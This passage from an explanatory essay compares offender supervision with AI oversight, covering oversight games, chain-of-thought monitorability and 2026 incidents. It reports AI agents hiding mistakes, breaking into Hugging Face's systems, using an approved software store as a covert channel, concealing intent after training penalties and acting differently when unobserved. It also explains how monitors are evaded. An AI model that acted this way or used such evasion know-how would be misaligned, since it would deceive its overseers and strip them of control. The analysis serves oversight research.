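The larger problem is that Engels and colleagues never ran a chain. They played single games and multiplied the results, which is correct only if the steps are independent. They acknowledged that real steps may depend on one another. For example, a flawed model that slipped through an early step might deliberately approve the next model. The multiplication also assumes that a model can be trusted once its overseer wins. But catching a model that has planted a backdoor is a reason to distrust it. Someone would then have to retrain the model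 and confirm that the retraining worked, which none of the four games tested.

For comparison, Engels and colleagues cited safety standards for other technologies, such as fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor. None of their estimates for a 400-point gap comes anywhere near such a standard. They also pointed out that a developer would have to succeed repeatedly. If *p* is the chance that one attempt fails and a new attempt takes place every *τ* months, the chance of no failure after *t* months is

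(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

If oversight has a 1% chance of failing each month, the chance that it has never failed drops to one half after 69 months. A persistent offender is eventually caught for the same reason, but here the overseer is the one who must avoid even a single failure.

### Prompted opponents and later proposals

The opponents in these games deceived because the researchers told them to. A model that has learned to deceive in training might do it more consistently or more skilfully. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models for the purpose, but many of the 14 were commercial products that outsiders couldn't retrain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the 14, refused to take part in the wargames so often that the researchers left it out of them.

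General ability was also hard to measure. Chatbot Arena ratings depend partly on how much voters like a model's answers, not only on its ability, and Engels and colleagues suspected that this caused some of the irregularities among weaker models. The slopes in all four games depend on these ratings. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025, so even the strongest model in the study is now far behind the best available. The slopes may be steeper or shallower for newer models.

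Later work on the problem has mainly developed theory and new methods. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats the relationships that Engels and colleagues measured as observations that need a theory, and offers one about how to divide limited checking among AI systems. It includes a test for when checking hides an AI system's real competence, which can happen if a reviewer quietly corrects so many errors that the finished work looks reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with statistical guarantees for AI agents that act over many steps. The method is applied while the agent is in use and doesn't require retraining the agent or staging a debate. Neither paper repeats the four games with newer models, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the slopes have changed.

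*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses a mathematical model of a judge with two advisers. It assumes that a more capable party is more often right, that the judge is weaker than at least one of the advisers, and that the judge almost always accepts their answer when they agree. Accepting it is sensible if the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose each adviser is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree on the wrong answer only 1% of the time. If the judge settles 70% of their disagreements correctly, it is right about 94% of the time, more often than either adviser. But if both advisers make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time with no warning.

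Two copies of one model might well make the same mistakes. Engels and colleagues raised a more serious version of this weakness in their own debate game, where advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A more capable judge would be harder to fool, but debate is meant for cases where no such judge is available.

### Reasoning that the overseer can't read

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who reads it may learn what a model is about to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading this reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The research behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that the most advanced models could generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

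Whether this will last depends partly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

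In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI examined two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to an overseer: solving problems without writing any reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's internal design also improved this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models had produced, could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

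An invented example shows how this could lower the detection rate. A monitor catches 90% of breaches when the model writes out its reasoning and 50% when it sees only the model's actions. If the model can carry out 10% of its breaches without writing anything, and does so whenever it can, the monitor catches 86% overall. If better pretraining raises that share to 60%, the monitor catches 66%. The monitor has not changed, but it has less to read. A more capable monitor could make better use of the actions but could not recover reasoning that the model never wrote. In this respect, the problem is more like an offender using an undeclared phone than one defeating the software on a declared phone.

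Wang and colleagues called their two measures imperfect proxies, and neither shows how often an overseer detects breaches. A model that can reason without writing may still write out its reasoning, particularly on hard tasks where writing helps. Their conclusion is a forecast from trends in the two abilities, so it is weaker evidence than a count of missed breaches would be.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous draganover (2026), collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover calls on all the leading AI companies to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can complete this way, as OpenAI has done. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues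 (2026), finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had anticipated.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of how developers train them after pretraining. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues, because a larger model may be able to solve more problems without writing out steps, yet rely more on the steps it does write. If so, overseers would have more reason to trust the written steps, although there would be fewer of them to read.

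Developers may also be able to train models to reveal more in their written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages this reasoning to keep as much information as possible about the model's final output. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model what any particular monitor looks for. It largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. If it also works on the most capable models, developers could offset some of the loss that Wang and colleagues expect, though they would have to keep doing so as pretraining improves.

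## How far the offender record applies to AI systems

The argument from offenders to AI systems has three premises:

1. As offenders become more skilled, the same overseer catches a smaller share of their breaches.
2. Whatever causes this among offenders also operates when people or weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones.
3. AI systems will become much more capable than their overseers.

If all three are true, overseers will catch a shrinking share of AI systems' breaches. But the offender record doesn't establish that skill lowers the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate separately for skilled and unskilled offenders, and most failures with a known cause came from undeclared devices, staff shortages or ignored warnings.

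A weaker argument avoids this problem. Overseers of offenders miss many breaches that take no skill, so AI developers should expect to miss some too, even when the AI system is no more capable than its reviewers. This argument assumes only that oversight of AI has similar gaps.

### Tax audits at the top of the income distribution

Research on tax evasion comes closer to showing what happens as the supervised party becomes more sophisticated. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of taxpayers, regardless of suspicion. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people across most of the income range had left 4% to 5% of their true income unreported, but found only 0.6% unreported in the top 0.01%.

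Either the richest taxpayers were unusually honest or the auditors missed more of their evasion. Guyton and colleagues could test this because a crackdown that began in 2008 led tens of thousands of people to disclose foreign accounts. Auditors doing random checks had already examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 people who later joined a disclosure programme, and had flagged fewer than five of them. That implies a detection rate of about 4% at most. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because people already caught by an audit were less likely to disclose later.

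Targeted audits support the same conclusion. They covered only 17% of the top 0.01% each year but found more than 20 times as much unpaid tax as the random audits implied for the whole group.

Auditors also missed income hidden inside private companies. The profits of partnerships and S corporations count as their owners' personal income, and random audits of the owners found about 5% of those profits unreported, compared with 37% for sole traders. Auditors usually examined the owner's tax return but not the company's. When the IRS audited a random sample of S corporations directly, for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% of their income unreported.

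Guyton and colleagues estimated how much unreported income these two kinds of evasion would add. Including them raises the top 1%'s share of all unreported income from 11.4% to between 20.7% and 44.2%. It also raises the group's unreported income from 2.3% of its true income to a best estimate of 9.2%, which implies that auditors found about a quarter of it. The low and high estimates imply that auditors found roughly 40% and 15%, respectively. All these detection rates are probably too high, because the estimates leave out other evasion that the auditors missed.

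In the 2021 version of their paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues estimated that the top 1% did not report 21% of their true income, including 6 percentage points of sophisticated evasion that random audits missed. The wide ranges in the revision show better than these single figures how much the estimates depend on assumptions. Auten and Splinter, economists who also used audit data, attributed about 18% of all unreported income to the top 1%. Guyton and colleagues think this is too low because those data miss most foreign and company evasion.

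They explain the pattern by arguing that concealment has a fixed cost, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake. In an invented example, advisers charge $50,000 for a scheme that cuts the chance of discovery from 30% to 5%, and anyone discovered must repay the tax plus an equal penalty. The scheme lowers the expected loss by an amount equal to half the tax evaded, so it saves money only for someone evading more than $100,000. A very capable AI system might devise its own concealment with almost no effort, and so have reason to hide even small breaches.

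However, wealthy people can buy expertise they don't have. A rich surgeon with a good accountant may know nothing about tax. Wealth also changes where income comes from. In the bottom 99%, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to the IRS. At the top, much more comes from companies that the taxpayer may control. So some of the fall in detection reflects what auditors could see. The S corporation audits support this. They used examiners from the same IRS division as the random audits of individuals, and found far more by examining the companies' books.

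Sophisticated evasion may still have escaped some direct inspections. Among large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1%, examiners found only about 5% of income unreported. Yet high-income owners of large S corporations were especially likely to use an insurance scheme that the IRS considers abusive.

The tax evidence moderately supports the premise that detection falls as the supervised party becomes more sophisticated, if the overseer's procedures stay the same. It also shows how an overseer can recover. The IRS made progress on foreign accounts by forcing banks to hand over records, so its auditors didn't need to become cleverer than the evaders' advisers.

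### Gaps that oversight of offenders and AI share

In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compared theories of human crime with 18 incidents in which AI systems broke their rules, mostly during training or testing. The incidents were made public between February and September 2026. In the most serious, AI agents working on an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Each main gap in the supervision of offenders has a counterpart in these incidents.

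| Gap | Offenders | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer sees only some channels | Undeclared phones | A monitor that covered 20% of samples took six weeks to catch models writing themselves instructions to hide mistakes |
| Warnings exceed the capacity to respond | Tag breaches with no recorded outcome | OpenAI staff saw problems in late May but did not respond adequately; reviewing its agents' logs will take months |
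| Undetected breaches leave no record | Devices disclosed only in polygraph tests | Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents |
| Permitted channels can carry harm | Bankman-Fried's approved visitor | Agents used an approved software store as a message board |

Lemieux and Abouzeid found that theories about opportunity and control fit these incidents better than theories about emotion or social ties. In routine activity theory, for example, a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. The theory takes the offender's motive as given, so it can describe an AI system without any claim about what the system wants. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the incidents fit the pattern the theory describes. In most cases, developers chose whether to disclose the incident, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

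The break-in at Hugging Face took technical skill, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. But no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. OpenAI reports that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. As with Arion Kurtaj's hotel hacks, skill explains the damage better than it explains why nobody intervened.

### Advantages of the AI overseer

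A developer can control an AI system's whole computing environment, so the system has no equivalent of an offender's second phone. The developer also doesn't have to persuade a judge that a restriction is reasonably necessary. But the developer has to configure the environment correctly. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the people who set up the tests had left it open by mistake, so the models reached real systems.

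Developers can also run the same situation repeatedly and change one condition each time, which no court can do with an offender. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%), a kind of rate that probation services don't publish. Anthropic replayed situations from its incidents and found that its newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for an older one.

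Developers can repeat a test to estimate the highest rate at which a model is likely to misbehave. If a developer finds no breaches in 300 independent runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate in that situation is below 1%, provided that it would have noticed any breach. This estimate may not hold outside the test if the model can detect when it is being tested. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, one model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

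Developers can also inspect a model's internal calculations, which has no good human equivalent. They can record every number a model computes, whereas a polygraph records only bodily reactions. However, researchers can't yet reliably read a model's intentions from those numbers.

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage of staff, since software can read every alert. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), calls this approach promising but potentially perilous. The reviewers may have the same faults as the systems they watch, and people may come to rely on them too much. A probation officer who misses a breach affects one caseload, while a flaw in a widely used AI reviewer could affect every company that uses it.

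### Advantages of the AI system

Judge Kaplan could look for an expert who knew more about encrypted apps than Sam Bankman-Fried did, but there may be no expert who knows more than a sufficiently capable AI system. Kolt compares this to the old problem in economics of hiring someone for knowledge the employer lacks, and quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's conclusion that the employer "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

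The tax research shows how this can also distort an overseer's estimate of what it misses. The IRS estimates undetected evasion by assuming that its best auditors catch everything and calculating how much the others miss. Guyton and colleagues objected that foreign accounts escaped even thorough auditors. A developer who judged its reviewers against the best human expert would likewise leave out of its estimate anything the expert missed. Testing reviewers with planted breaches avoids part of the problem, but only for the kinds of breach that somebody knows how to plant.

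An AI agent's speed shortens the time available to respond. English officials can wait up to 53 hours for details of an electronic tag breach. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any suspicious activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, but an agent that works 20 times as fast as a person could do ten hours' work in that time. An automatic pause would help, and a developer can pause software far more easily than a probation officer can detain someone.

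Copies of an AI system can work together on a scale that few hacking groups could match. About 700 agents took part in the attack that reached Hugging Face, and agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI attributes the scale of the intrusion partly to agents pooling their work.

Having many copies may also help the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of catching each copy's breach. If 700 copies each commit one and the chances are independent, the overseer has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. It can then retrain or withdraw every copy, whereas arresting one hacker doesn't reform the others. But if all 700 hide the breach in the same way and the overseer can't recognise it, the overseer catches none. Copies don't always behave alike (some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack), but no one has measured how similar their evasions are.

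### Punishment and the certainty of being caught

Monitoring offenders works partly through fear of being caught. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, says that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment itself. It adds that even very harsh punishment deters little when offenders think they have only a slim chance of being caught. A review for the research company NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment second in importance and its severity last.

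With people, a low detection rate means that the overseer misses more breaches and that the threat of punishment deters fewer of them. An AI system may not be deterred at all. In a hypothetical case, monitoring catches 30% of breaches, and the threat of punishment cuts a person's breaches from 100 to 50, of which 35 go undetected. An AI system that ignores the threat commits all 100, and 70 go undetected at the same detection rate.

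Kolt argues that fines and prison have no clear equivalent for AI agents, which don't by default value money or freedom. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to change an AI agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds as people do. Developers could train a system to value its own money or freedom, but Kolt thinks this might backfire, because a system that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

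Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, take the opposite view. They argue that an AI system built to maximise a numerical goal can be easier to deter than a person, because it treats a penalty as a cost. Such a system commits a breach only if

gain > chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose a system would gain 5 points by disobeying, the penalty is 1,000 points and the chance of being caught is 1%. The expected penalty is 10 points, which is more than the gain, so the system obeys. For a system that decides this way, a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Research on people has found that it seldom does for them.

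But the formula still depends on the capability gap. If the system gets better at concealment and cuts its chance of being caught to 0.1%, the expected penalty falls to 1 point, which is less than it gains from the breach. If it can avoid detection altogether, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Nerantzi and Sartor's main example is a trading program with an explicit goal of making profit. Their argument applies less clearly to language models, whose behaviour may not follow any single numerical goal.

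Training is the closest thing to punishment that developers now use, and it can teach models to conceal misbehaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for writing about misbehaviour in their reasoning. The models hid their intent and kept misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with offenders who respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. They don't claim the mechanism is the same, but the practical lesson is to avoid penalising the signals a monitor relies on.

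A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building legal compliance into an AI agent's decisions in advance, and punishing people who fail to do so. Punishment could then deter again, since developers do respond to fines, but its effect would still depend on someone finding out that the AI system had broken a rule.

### Whether the comparison should worry developers

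The best reason for developers to worry is that offenders should be easier to oversee than AI systems. Most offenders are ordinary computer users who work at human speed and have reason to fear prison. Police and probation officers can search their homes, yet still miss breaches that required no expertise. AI developers have far more money and technical knowledge than a probation service, but in 2026 some of them also left channels unmonitored and failed to act on early warnings. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the organisations ran security tests without the safeguards they used in products, although the UK AI Security Institute did so deliberately. If ordinary lapses are this common, an AI system may not need superior skill to escape notice.

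The case against applying the offender record to AI systems is that it covers the wrong problems. Developers can fix many of the failures it documents by controlling the environment and using software to read alerts. The record includes no offender who can outthink every available expert or work as thousands of copies. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the further possibility that AI agents might not reproduce human patterns of behaviour at all, particularly when they interact with each other. For example, theories of how people learn crime from their associates assume something like human agency and intention.

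This objection means that offender data can't be used to predict how quickly detection will fall as AI systems improve. Even the tax audits can't be used to estimate that rate, because income is such a rough proxy for expertise. Experiments that vary the models are much better suited to measuring it, and the effect of greater capability differed across the four oversight games.

The objection is less convincing against the weaker argument about ordinary lapses. That argument concerns the people and organisations doing the overseeing, and humans oversee both offenders and AI systems. A developer may be able to close every gap in the table above, but the 2026 incidents show that a gap can stay open even when someone has the means to close it.
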